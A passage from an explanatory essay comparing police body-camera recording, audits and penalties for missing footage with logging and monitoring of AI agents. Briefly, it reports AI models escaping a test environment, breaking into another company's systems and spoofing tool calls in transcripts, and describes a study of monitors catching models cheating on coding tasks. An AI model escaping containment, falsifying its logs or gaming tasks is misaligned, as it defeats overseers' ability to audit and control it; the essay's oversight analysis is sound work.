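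Suppose the bank decides 10,000 applications a month and refuses 2,000. If it kept every log for two years, it would hold 240,000 at a time. If it kept refusals for two years and approvals for one month, it would hold 56,000. An applicant could still find out why the agent refused her, but nobody could check whether it had approved other people whose payslips had the same mismatch. To allow that comparison, the bank could also keep a random tenth of approvals for the full two years. It would then hold 74,400 logs, less than a third of the full archive.

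## Recording that starts without a human decision

A police department can take the decision to record away from the officer by having cameras film the whole shift or by having another device start them when something happens. São Paulo's police began with whole-shift recording and moved to remote and automatic starts after a dispute that reached Brazil's Supreme Court.

### How an automatic trigger works

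1. A sensor detects an event that often comes with trouble. A holster sensor detects that the officer has drawn a pistol, a stun gun reports that the officer has armed it, and a unit in the patrol car registers the siren or an opening door.
2. The sensor sends out a short radio signal, typically over Bluetooth.
3. Cameras in standby nearby pick up the signal.
4. Each camera saves its buffer as the start of a file and keeps recording.

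The signal also reaches colleagues' cameras, so one drawn pistol may produce videos from several angles.

A trigger responds only to what its sensor can detect. If an officer on foot punches somebody without drawing a weapon, nothing starts the camera. A sensor on the car door causes unneeded recording, because it also starts the camera when the officer gets out to buy lunch.

Atlanta's recording rate rose sharply after the police department bought cameras that can start automatically. The department made other changes too, so the audits can't show how much of the rise came from automatic starts. A department could measure the effect by fitting the sensors that trigger recording to randomly chosen cars and comparing their recording rates with those of other cars.

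It should then look at force incidents separately, because in the imaginary department described earlier, sensors that caught every force incident would double the number of force videos but barely change the overall recording rate.

### The Bakersfield failure

The main argument for automatic triggers is that an officer may well have no time to press a button when a shooting unfolds quickly. Police in Bakersfield, California, for example, shot and killed a man on the night of 14 October 2026 (Hoyle, 2026, *1 shot and killed in an officer-involved shooting near Monitor Street*). "Everything happened really fast," Patricia Killian said of the shooting (Hoyle, 2026, *Southeast Bakersfield family left traumatized by officer-involved shooting*).

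In November the police chief, Brent Stratton, explained a camera malfunction during a shooting on Pacheco Road, apparently the same shooting. He said recent updates to the patrol cars had caused a fault that stopped officers' cameras from starting automatically, and that the problem had since been corrected (Hart, 2026, *Bakersfield police chief explains body-camera malfunction during Pacheco Road officer-involved shooting*).

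With an automatic trigger, control of the off switch passes to whoever maintains the trigger. In Bakersfield that was whoever updated the cars, and they may not have known that the update affected the cameras. As with a shared log setting, one faulty update can disable the trigger in every car that receives it. Officers can normally still start a camera by hand, but they have less reason to check that it is recording if they expect the car to start it.

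A department could catch such a fault without waiting for a shooting to reveal it. If its patrol cars log when their sirens turn on, the department could check every night whether the cameras' own logs show a recording starting at each of those times.

### Whole-shift cameras in São Paulo

Brazil's military police are uniformed state forces that patrol the streets. In December 2019, São Paulo's force moved in on a street party in Paraisópolis, a poor neighbourhood of the state capital. The crowd fled into a narrow alley, where nine people aged 14 to 23 died in the crush. Under public pressure, Governor João Doria announced a camera programme called Olho Vivo in July 2020. It began the next month with 500 cameras donated by Motorola, according to NEV-USP, a university centre for research on violence, and FBSP, a non-profit that studies public security (2024).

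The cameras filmed the whole shift without anyone pressing a button. NEV-USP (2024) described the programme as apparently the first of its kind in the world. The whole-shift video had no sound, so officers still had to press the button when they dealt with an incident. The programme grew to 10,125 cameras in the capital and its surroundings.

Police killings then fell sharply. Brazil's Supreme Court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), summarised the evaluations in its December 2024 ruling, *Suspensão de Liminar 1.696*. FBSP and UNICEF reported that killings fell by 76.2 per cent in battalions with cameras. A study by the Fundação Getúlio Vargas, a Brazilian university, carried out with the police, found 57 per cent fewer deaths and 63 per cent fewer injuries from police action after the cameras arrived. The number of officers killed on duty also fell, from 14 in 2019 to six in 2022.

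These reductions are far larger than the average in the Campbell review, but neither study was a randomized trial. São Paulo introduced the cameras while its police were under pressure to use less force, so the cameras may not have caused all of the reduction. In its recommendations, the Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública (FBSP, 2025) favours uninterrupted recording but warns that buying the technology is not enough without political support and a programme to control the use of force.

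Later figures support that warning. Police in the state killed 773 people in the first eleven months of 2024, up from 479 in the same period of 2023, although the whole-shift cameras were still in use. That is a rise of 61 per cent, though the ruling also gives it as 46 per cent. Five of the ten deadliest battalions in 2024 had cameras, including the deadliest, which killed 55 people. Units sent on the most dangerous operations may kill more people with or without cameras, so this list doesn't measure the cameras' effect. Omega Research Foundation's *Brazil* (2025) links the rise in killings to declining political support for the programme and weaker institutions behind it.

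Officers could also defeat a camera without switching it off. Between July and November 2024 the state's public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, made 457 requests for footage. The police left 221 unanswered, and the defenders were able to analyse 100 of the rest. They found obstacles to recording or obtaining the footage in 68 of those cases:

| Obstacle | Share of obstacles |
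|---|---|
| Officer took the camera off and left it in the car or elsewhere | 39% |
| Something covered the camera, or it pointed at the officer's face, an arm or the ground | 32% |
| The officer wearing the camera moved away from the scene | 24% |
| Officer switched the camera off | 5% |

In 36 of the 100 cases, officers had not pressed the button, so any whole-shift video would have had no sound. The defenders were asking the court to make cameras compulsory, and their requests probably concerned disputed cases, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary shifts. They show, however, that officers have several ways to keep an encounter off the video even when recording is always on.

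### Why the state gave up continuous recording

A new state government took office in 2023 and replaced Olho Vivo with Muralha Paulista, a broader programme of police technology. In May 2024 it invited bids for 12,000 cameras that would not record the whole shift. The state said storing routine footage cost too much. According to the Brazilian news outlet Brasil de Fato, it also said that cameras which record continuously have problems with battery life.

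Critics replied that officers would often leave the new cameras off. NEV-USP (2024) cited Brazilian and foreign studies in which officers, on average, failed to start their cameras in 70 per cent of incidents. Auditors found a similar failure rate in Philadelphia's 22nd District, but a much lower one in the 24th.

The state's answer was that the officer would no longer be the only one who could start the camera. The control room would be able to start it remotely, and several triggers would start it automatically. Each video would include the 90 seconds before the start. Some of these features changed or disappeared over the following year:

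| Feature | Promised in mid-2024 | Position in December 2024 | Settlement of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room starts the camera | Yes | In development, with tests due on 10 December | On every dispatch |
| Camera starts near an incident | Within 50 metres of the incident's location | Within about 10 metres of a camera already recording | Same as December |
| Camera restarts if the officer stops it during an incident | Yes | In development | Within one minute |
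| Camera starts at the sound of a gunshot | Yes | Motorola still studying it | Not included |

The location trigger failed because the state found that it would start the cameras of officers who were merely passing an incident, drain their batteries and overload the police servers. The Bluetooth replacement avoids these problems but works only if one camera is already recording, so someone, or the control room, still has to start that one.

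### The Supreme Court dispute

The case grew out of Operation Escudo, a 2023 police operation on the São Paulo coast that followed the killing of an officer and left 28 civilians dead. The public defenders sued to make cameras compulsory in such operations. A judge partly agreed, but the president of the state court suspended the order because of the cost. The defenders took the dispute to the Supreme Court, which at first gave the state time to organise its own programme and then monitored whether it kept its promises.

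In July 2024 the state told the court that Motorola's sample cameras had met every requirement of the tender, including remote activation. It signed a R$105 million contract with the company in September. By December it had conceded that several functions were still in development. A researcher from NEV-USP pointed out that the contract's test plan did not cover the Bluetooth trigger. He also found that the promised restart would only send an alert to the control room, which could then start the camera.

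A four-year-old boy died during a police action in Santos in November. According to press reports, none of the eight officers involved wore a camera, because their battalion had not received any.

On 9 December 2024 the court's president, Luís Roberto Barroso, ordered the state to keep the whole-shift cameras until it had evidence that the new ones worked. He asked for an independent technical audit, followed by a field trial with the old cameras still in use. He also made cameras compulsory in police operations. A second ruling later that month, the STF's *SL 1696 / SP* (2024), temporarily limited that requirement to regions that had cameras. The force had about 10,000 cameras for some 80,000 officers, according to Expresso Carioca's *STF define regras para uso de câmeras corporais pela PM*.

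The state and the public defenders settled in May 2025. Under the terms in the STF's *Termo de Audiência de Conciliação* (2025), the state may switch to the new cameras and increase their number to 15,000, but it must install the functions in the table before using them. It must also investigate officers who break the rules and publish how often superiors find a blocked or deliberately diverted camera in the videos they review. The settlement does not repeat Barroso's demand for an independent audit and a field trial.

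Under the restart rule, if an officer stops recording during a dispatched incident, the camera starts again within 60 seconds and adds the previous 90 seconds from its buffer, so no images are lost. This works only if the camera still has power. The settlement does not specify whether the buffer includes sound, and some cameras' buffers do not record it.

The larger gap is encounters the control room never hears about. If an officer stops a teenager on the street, does not report it and leaves the camera off, no dispatch starts the recording. The old cameras would at least have filmed the stop, though without sound.

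According to *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais* (Nogueira, 2026), remote starts accounted for more than 93 per cent of recordings by August 2026. This suggests that the control room now starts most of the recordings that officers once started by hand, but it doesn't show what share of encounters are recorded. If 1,000 encounters were recorded and another 500 were not, the control room could have started 93 per cent of the recordings while only 67 per cent of encounters were recorded.

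Cameras in São Paulo still capture serious misconduct. In July 2026, officers' body-camera footage exposed a colleague who had held a revolver to a young man's head and pretended to play Russian roulette, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmera corporal grava policial militar de SP fazendo roleta-russa com adolescente* (2026).

Brazil's justice ministry prefers whole-shift recording in its guidelines, but the country has no federal rule on cameras, so requirements vary between states, forces and courts (Ribeiro, 2026, *Congresso travou regulação de câmeras corporais enquanto letalidade policial batia recorde*).

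### A recorder outside the agent's reach

São Paulo's control room can start a camera that an officer has left off, if it knows about the incident. Similarly, a gateway server can sit between an AI agent and everything the agent contacts, recording each request and reply as it passes them on. Because the gateway writes the log, the agent cannot leave out a request it has sent through the gateway.

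Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, describe this method and two others in which the software around the agent reports events or keeps a transcript. They work for JFrog, a software company, and their paper proposes a design but does not report any use of it. They want the logs kept where the agent cannot reach them, and cite an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An outside review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator who relied only on such a transcript could be misled about which tools the agent had used.

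A gateway has the same limit as the control room, because it records only what passes through it. If the loan agent can reach the credit bureau over another connection, or message the document-checking agent on the same machine, the gateway will miss that traffic. The bank's engineers have to close every other route. They also control the gateway, so someone outside the bank should be able to tell if they turn it off.

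Four further measures protect the log after the gateway has captured an event:

| Measure | What it can reveal or prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only storage, which accepts new entries but refuses changes and deletions | Later editing by the bank's staff | Entries that never reached the storage |
| A copy held by a second party | Loss or alteration of the bank's copy | Events missing from both copies |
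| Sequence numbers | An entry lost after it received a number | Events that never received one |
| A regular "still recording" signal | A recorder that has stopped | A working recorder that no longer receives events |

The last weakness resembles the Bakersfield fault. A camera waiting for a trigger may work perfectly and report no fault, even though the car can no longer start it. A better check would test the whole route from trigger to recording. The bank could send a made-up application through the agent every hour and look for its entries in the log, and an officer could turn on the siren at the start of each shift to see whether the camera starts recording.

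### A log of three entries

A tamper-evident log gives each entry a fingerprint, or hash, computed from the entry's content and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here h(i) is the fingerprint of entry i, and H is the function that computes it. Real logs use a function such as SHA-256, whose result is too long to work out by hand. In this simplified example, a two-digit number stands for each entry, and H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7 and the entry by 3, adds the results and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so H uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

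| Entry | Content | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit bureau: no missed payments | 14 | 7 × 0 + 3 × 14 = 42 | 42 |
| 2 | Document check: employer's name differs | 52 | 7 × 42 + 3 × 52 = 450 | 50 |
| 3 | Recommendation: refuse | 37 | 7 × 50 + 3 × 37 = 461 | 61 |

Suppose a bank employee deletes entry 2. An investigator who checks the log finds entry 3 directly after entry 1 and calculates 7 × 42 + 3 × 37 = 405, which gives 05. The value recorded in the log is 61, so something is missing.

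The employee could hide the deletion by replacing 61 with 05. The remaining log would then be consistent, and the investigator would discover the change only if somebody outside the bank had kept the original 61. In a long log, the employee would also have to recalculate every later fingerprint, but a computer can do that quickly.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, the log ends at entry 2 with the fingerprint 50, and both remaining fingerprints are correct. Again, only an outside copy of the fingerprint 61, or a note that the log had three entries, would show that an entry is missing.

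Suppose instead that the agent's software never recorded the document check. The log contains the credit bureau's reply and the recommendation, with the fingerprints 42 and 05, just like the log in which the employee deleted entry 2 and covered it up. This time, an outside copy wouldn't reveal the omission, because the chain protects only recorded entries and the outsider would also have received 05.

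The bank could send the log's latest fingerprint and the number of entries to its supervisor every minute, as part of the "still recording" signal. The supervisor would learn nothing about the applicants, since nobody can read an entry from a SHA-256 fingerprint. Entries written since the last signal would remain unprotected, so a bank that reported only at midnight could still remove a refusal logged at nine in the morning without being detected.

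### What a complete log would take, and what it costs

Fingerprints alone are not enough for an investigator to show that nothing is missing. The agent must be able to act only through the recorder, and the recorder must save each request before passing it on. Even then, the investigator needs an independent list of events, such as the credit bureau's.

A missing record could also block the next step. Kainan and Hershman propose that a company release code written by AI agents only if it has a signed record of the sessions that produced the code. They acknowledge that a signature shows who produced a record, not whether the record is complete or true. The bank could similarly refuse to send a decision letter unless it found the expected log entries for that application. This would catch a missing document check only if somebody had included that check in the list of expected entries.

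Recording need not take much time. Zhang also measured the speed of the prototype for personal computers, which had a median delay of under 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second. If the bank's agent processed 10,000 applications a month and logged nine entries for each, the prototype would record all 90,000 entries in under four minutes at that rate.

Zhang's prototype arranges its fingerprints in a Merkle tree instead of a chain. It combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Proving that a log of 10,000 entries contains a particular entry takes only 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. With a simple chain, an investigator might have to recalculate thousands of fingerprints. But the prototype does not yet compare its fingerprints with copies held outside it, so the bank and the supervisor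 could receive different versions of the log.

These are one developer's measurements of a prototype. They leave out the work of closing the other routes, storing the second copy, and investigating mismatches between the log and the credit bureau's list, and this work may be the larger expense.

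## Who reads the record and what a missing one costs

A recording has an effect only if somebody watches it and is willing to act on what it shows. Police departments usually control both steps, so even a complete recording may change nothing. Departments, courts and licensing boards decide what happens to an officer whose recording is missing.

### Footage the public never saw

In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined 101 deaths caused by police in June 2022. It confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year after the deaths, the authorities or victims' families had released video of only 33.

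ProPublica then asked for the video in the other 46 cases. In 26 of them, the authorities refused or never replied. In 14 they wanted a fee, which ranged from $19 to nearly $16,000, and in six they provided the video free.

State law explains some of the refusals. North Carolina requires a court order before police release footage to the public, and Kansas treats footage as confidential by default. But a policy that requires release doesn't guarantee it. The New York Police Department is supposed to publish video within 30 days of a critical incident. It had released video of 64 out of 380 such incidents, and had met the deadline for only two. The department cited privacy, local laws and its other policies.

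A released video may also be incomplete. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) describes the death of Miguel Richards, whom New York officers shot in his bedroom in 2017. It was the city's first police killing recorded by a body camera. A week later the department posted a compilation from four officers' cameras, and the commissioner praised the officers' restraint as "nothing short of exceptional". Richards's father later learned that the department had not released all the footage.

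Police can withhold a video from the public and still let investigators use it. But according to The Marshall Project (2023), the same investigation found that departments had withheld footage from the agencies that investigate misconduct and had often failed to discipline officers whose cameras recorded abuse.

When investigators do see footage, it can affect how they decide complaints. Seacrest and Snider cite a 2023 study in which cameras led to a 9.9 per cent increase in upheld complaints and fewer dismissals, although the Washington trial found no such change.

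Since 2023, courts in Colorado have made it harder to withhold footage. A 2020 state law gives police 21 days to release all unedited recordings of an incident if someone has complained of misconduct and someone requests the video. In July 2025, in *Ion Media Networks, Inc. v. West*, the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the release of footage of police killing a child, with the child's head blurred, over the family's objections. A trial judge ordered Aurora to release all its footage of officers killing Kilyn Lewis in 2024, after the city published only some of it (Roberts, in *Judge*).

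In April 2026 the appeals court also barred police from charging for footage of alleged misconduct, according to Roberts in *Court of Appeals*. The Boulder Reporting Lab reported that the case concerned a woman whom Boulder police had shot dead while she carried an air pistol. These rulings apply only in Colorado. Nobody can tell whether police across the country now release more footage unless someone repeats ProPublica's count.

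### How a lieutenant found 103 missing recordings

Departments may not know which recordings they have. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project's *Failure to activate* describes a lieutenant in Utah's Unified Police Department who looked for video of a case in which a suspect had confessed to arson and attempted homicide, and found none. It turned out that the officer, Mario Widdowson, had uploaded nothing in the first three months of 2023 and had failed to turn on his camera 103 times.

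Widdowson said he hadn't known it was that bad. His superiors had less excuse, because since 2019 they had given him at least four formal warnings, two corrective action plans and about 180 hours of unpaid suspension, partly for camera failures. A weekly count of each officer's uploads would have shown that he had none. The department fired him, and about six months later he was working for the police in nearby Cottonwood Heights.

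Only eight of the 35 Utah camera policies that the journalists reviewed set out how to audit recordings. Salt Lake City's police pointed out that a department can run audits without mentioning them in its policy, and said they check about 10 per cent of their officers each month. Chris Burbank, a former chief there, has heard other chiefs explain the lack of audits by saying they had no problem now but would have one if they looked at the footage.

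### Random and automated review

Police rarely watch footage unless there is a complaint or an upcoming trial. Seacrest and Snider note that a proper review takes longer than the video because the reviewer has to pause, rewind and take notes.

Random review is better at finding bad habits than rare, serious incidents. At Tempe's rate of one video per employee a month, a supervisor would see 12 of the roughly 665 videos that an officer in the Washington trial uploaded each year, or 1.8 per cent. If an officer hit somebody once and nobody complained, the supervisor would almost certainly miss it. But if the officer insulted people in a third of his videos, the supervisor would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one example in a year (1 − (2/3)¹²).

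Software can go through all the footage. Truleo, a product from a Chicago company, transcribes the sound and flags unprofessional language as well as good conduct. Researchers have tested this kind of review in randomized trials:

- *Arizona.* For six months, randomly chosen officers in Apache Junction and Casa Grande worked under Truleo review. They earned more "high professionalism" ratings than their colleagues, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. Combined results for the two departments were less certain once the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested (*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*).
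- *Two large agencies.* In a department under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform, substandard conduct became less common. In an agency without outside oversight, highly professional encounters became more common (*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026)).

I give more weight to the force figures than to the professionalism ratings. In Arizona, Truleo itself produced the ratings, so officers could have improved their ratings by learning which phrases it scores highly.

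The software also makes mistakes. It might flag an officer for swearing when he was only quoting a suspect. Because Truleo analyses sound, it would miss a silent punch and could not analyse a muted video. Officers in a 2025 study considered AI review significantly less fair than review by a supervisor, even when the supervisor picked videos at random. Seacrest and Snider suggest letting the software flag footage and having a person decide what to do about it.

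Civilian reviewers provide a check from outside the department. O'Keeffe reports that in Suffolk County they agreed with Internal Affairs in 92 per cent of the 228 cases they reviewed. The police union took this as proof of its members' professionalism. But when a recording is missing, civilian reviewers and Internal Affairs may agree only because neither has that evidence.

### When switching off pays

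Suppose an officer is about to do something he wants to hide. If he thinks only about punishment, switching off the camera pays when:

chance that somebody notices the gap × penalty for the gap < chance that somebody reviews the recording × penalty for what it shows

Suppose a reprimand for a missing recording counts as a penalty of 5 and dismissal for misconduct as 100. If there is a 0.1 chance that somebody notices the gap and a 0.3 chance that somebody reviews the recording, the expected penalty is 0.5 for switching off and 30 for recording. The table varies these numbers one at a time.

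| Change | Expected cost of switching off | Expected cost of recording | Cheaper for the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | Switching off |
| Somebody notices every gap | 1 × 5 = 5 | 30 | Switching off |
| The penalty for a gap equals the penalty for misconduct | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 30 | Switching off |
| The penalty for a gap is four times the penalty for misconduct | 0.1 × 400 = 40 | 30 | Recording |
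| Somebody reviews every recording | 0.5 | 1 × 100 = 100 | Switching off |
| Somebody reviews one recording in 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 | Recording |
| The penalty for misconduct falls to 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | Recording |

With these numbers, noticing every gap would not solve the problem if the department only hands out reprimands. If the department changed only the penalty for a gap, it would have to raise it above 300, three times the penalty for the misconduct itself. Moderate increases in both detection and penalties work better. If somebody notices half the gaps and the penalty for a gap equals the penalty for the misconduct, the expected penalty for switching off is 50, and the officer is better off leaving the camera on.

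When a department reviews more footage, an officer has more to fear from the recording and so more reason to switch the camera off. A department that buys automated review should therefore also check for missing videos, and trials of the software should report how often officers record. Officers would also leave their cameras on if nobody watched the footage or misconduct went unpunished, but then the recordings would be useless.

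The calculation leaves out that a bystander's phone may record the misconduct anyway, that few officers plan a punch in advance, and that the video may clear an officer who did nothing wrong. The inequality describes the incentive for someone with something to hide, and it doesn't explain most missing recordings.

### Colorado's law on missing footage

Utah's records show a typical discipline scale. Most of the officers received a formal reprimand, some lost pay or a place on a specialist team, and two lost their jobs. A law that Colorado passed in 2020, after George Floyd's death, added consequences that a police chief cannot waive (*C.R.S. Section 24-31-902*).

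| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The officer failed to turn on a required camera or tampered with it | Investigators, judges and juries may infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct |
| The officer failed in this way, and prosecutors want to use something he saw or heard | The court presumes that the evidence is inadmissible, unless prosecutors can rebut this |
| The failure was intentional | The employer must discipline the officer, up to dismissal |
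| He meant to conceal wrongdoing or obstruct justice | The state board suspends his certification to work as an officer for at least a year |
| He meant to do so, and somebody died or suffered serious injury | The board permanently revokes his certification |

The first two consequences do not apply if the camera malfunctioned and the officer did not know about it or could not fix it in time, as long as records show that he tested the camera at the start of the shift.

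The inference lets a jury treat a missing recording as if it showed misconduct, but the officer may still be better off without a video. Once somebody sues, the lawyers will notice the gap, just as they would certainly have watched the recording. If a damning video carries a penalty of 100 and the jury draws the inference half the time, switching the camera off carries an expected penalty of 50. The inference also does not apply in criminal proceedings against the officer, where he has the most to lose.

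Three recent cases show how the rules work in court:

- *A muted camera.* An officer in Cañon City muted his camera during a search because people around him were having private conversations. He then asked a motel clerk for the suspect's room number and, he said, forgot to turn the sound back on. Her answer was the only basis for choosing which room to search. The trial judge barred his testimony and threw out the drugs found there. In December 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Havens* (2025) reversed this, because prosecutors should have had a chance to rebut the presumption. They did not have to provide a written explanation for the missing sound.
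- *Twenty unrecorded minutes.* A judge in Logan County excluded officers' testimony about roughly 20 minutes of police activity in the case of a driver accused of fleeing. Prosecutors appealed before trial, but the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Schneider* (2026) held that it had no power to hear such an appeal.
- *A deleted video.* A Denver officer searched an abandoned car linked to a police chase and marked his video as a "non-event", to be deleted after 30 days. The judge agreed to tell jurors that they could infer misconduct, which prosecutors called a "massive blow". She also reduced the charge from a felony to a misdemeanour, although she thought the officer had been careless rather than dishonest. An appeals court restored the felony in November 2025 but left the instruction alone, because prosecutors had not challenged it (The Gazette's *Appeals court reinstates felony charge,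 reverses Denver judge's sanction on prosecution* (2025)).

In all three cases, the missing recording hurt the prosecution. That helps defendants, but it may not deter an officer who wants to hide his own conduct, because if he hits somebody and makes no arrest, there is no prosecution for the missing recording to hurt.

### How often anyone applies the penalties

The Utah journalists asked 48 agencies for disciplinary records covering six and a half years. They found that 11 agencies had disciplined 25 officers over camera violations. One of them, Karson Garcia of the Ogden police, had failed to turn on his camera in 47 cases. After he left it off during an incident in which he used force, he was suspended for two days and lost his place on the SWAT team. The other officer Unified fired, Brandon Lyman, had turned on his camera seven times in three months, once by accident. He later got a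 job with the state's corrections department.

Loss of certification is meant to stop a fired officer from moving to another department, but Colorado's board learns of misconduct mostly from the departments themselves. KUNC's *Rogue cops still licensed to carry a badge despite government reforms* (2023) reported that the board's public database listed any disciplinary action since January 2022 for only 186 of about 13,000 officers. The board could fine departments that failed to report misconduct but had not done so.

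The Colorado POST Board's *POST Board Meeting Record of Proceedings* (2025) lists 18 officers who lost or gave up their certification, at least temporarily. Nine had lied or left out important facts, and none is listed for a camera violation. One meeting is not enough to establish a rate, and some of the lies may have concerned cameras. But officers can lose certification over a camera violation only if they are found to have meant to conceal something, which is hard to prove when the evidence is missing.

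Suffolk County police say camera violations have led to training and, "when appropriate, discipline". A local campaign group asked for the disciplinary records in 2025 and again in 2026. By September the department had not produced them.

### Honest failures

Officers object that strict penalties punish honest mistakes. One officer in West Valley City, Utah, has a camera violation on his record because he joined a pursuit on his way to work, before he could pick up his camera. Footage can also be missing because a battery failed or because the rules sometimes require officers to stop recording. The Colorado State Patrol warns its troopers that the presumption against unrecorded evidence applies whether or not they meant to leave something unrecorded.

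Burbank has little sympathy for forgetfulness, and told the Utah journalists that officers "don't forget their Taser". But an empty holster is easier for an officer to notice than a muted camera that is still on his chest.

The imaginary department with the 91 per cent recording rate lacks 884 recordings, including 100 of force incidents. Its routine failure rate would explain only 16 of those 100. Even if the other 84 were all deliberate, a flat penalty for every missing recording would fall on an honest officer nine times out of ten. On the same assumption, if the department investigated only the missing force recordings, 84 of the 100 would be deliberate.

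A department can therefore reserve its harshest penalties for missing footage of serious incidents and respond to other gaps with training, unless they become a habit. It still has to make allowances for officers who were under attack and had no time to start recording.

Colorado's evidence rule is easier to defend without proof of intent, because it mainly decides which side is disadvantaged when evidence is lost, and only the police controlled the camera. In Utah, an officer did not get his broken camera repaired, which also left his department without video to answer a family's complaint of excessive force.

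### What a missing AI log could cost

The same calculation applies to a company whose log might reveal a breach of the law. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaking the logging duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The same maximum applies to many breaches that a log could reveal, such as a deployer's failure to arrange proper human oversight.

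If the two fines are equal, a company can expect to pay less by leaving out the log whenever a regulator is less likely to notice the gap than to read the log. The log could also expose the company to data protection fines and claims for compensation, which gives it another reason to leave it out. Giving a regulator incomplete or misleading information carries a lower maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €20 million, compared with €60 million for breaking the logging duties. Authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional when they set the fine. The logging duties do not apply yet, so nobody has paid such a fine.

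Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in civil cases in American federal courts. A company has to preserve evidence once it expects, or should expect, a lawsuit. Suppose an American version of the bank automatically deletes its logs after 14 days, and a lawyer writes on day 10 to say that a rejected applicant will sue. The bank must stop the deletion. If it doesn't, and the applicant cannot get the information elsewhere, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to her case.

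The judge can tell jurors to presume that the log was unfavourable to the bank only if the bank intended to deprive her of it; even extreme carelessness is not enough. If the lawyer writes on day 20, the log is already gone and Rule 37(e) normally provides no remedy. The rule also doesn't cover entries that the software never recorded. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by storing little before anybody complains.

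The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does not require proof of intent. It covers products, including software, that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the log. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court must presume that the pump was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

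A manufacturer that never kept a log has nothing to disclose. But the directive also presumes a defect when a product does not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Its preamble gives the example of a product without the logging equipment required by law. For AI in medical devices, the AI Act's logging requirement starts only in August 2028.

| Rule | Is intent necessary? | What the court may or must presume | Does it cover a record nobody made? |
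|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's camera law | No | The footage would have shown misconduct | Yes |
| US Rule 37(e) | Yes, for the presumption | The lost information was unfavourable | No |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | The product was defective | Only if the law required the product to be able to log |

The directive would not help the loan applicant or the rejected job applicant in Belgium, because it covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume fault if they refused. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.

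The job applicant may have another legal option. In a 2012 case brought by Galina Meister, a rejected engineer, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

### Reading AI logs at scale

Companies mostly use software to search AI logs, and people read the entries it flags or those related to a fault or complaint. The AI Act does not specify how much of a log anyone must read.

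The reliability of automated monitors depends on what they can see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to detect another's cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating they were looking for when it could read the other model's reasoning, but 60 per cent when it saw only that model's actions. The higher figure depends on the model writing down what it is doing, which became less common in Google's accidental training experiment.

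Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of the bank's 10,000 monthly decisions are wrong. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the errors and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound decisions would flag 45 bad decisions and 199 good ones, so fewer than one alert in five would point to an actual error. If each check takes ten minutes, the bank's staff would need about 41 hours to check the 244 alerts, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to read every file.

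That would be a large saving, but staff who find nothing wrong in four out of five alerts may start to approve them without looking, much as the loan officer approved a refusal in eleven seconds. The bank could test the staff by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch.
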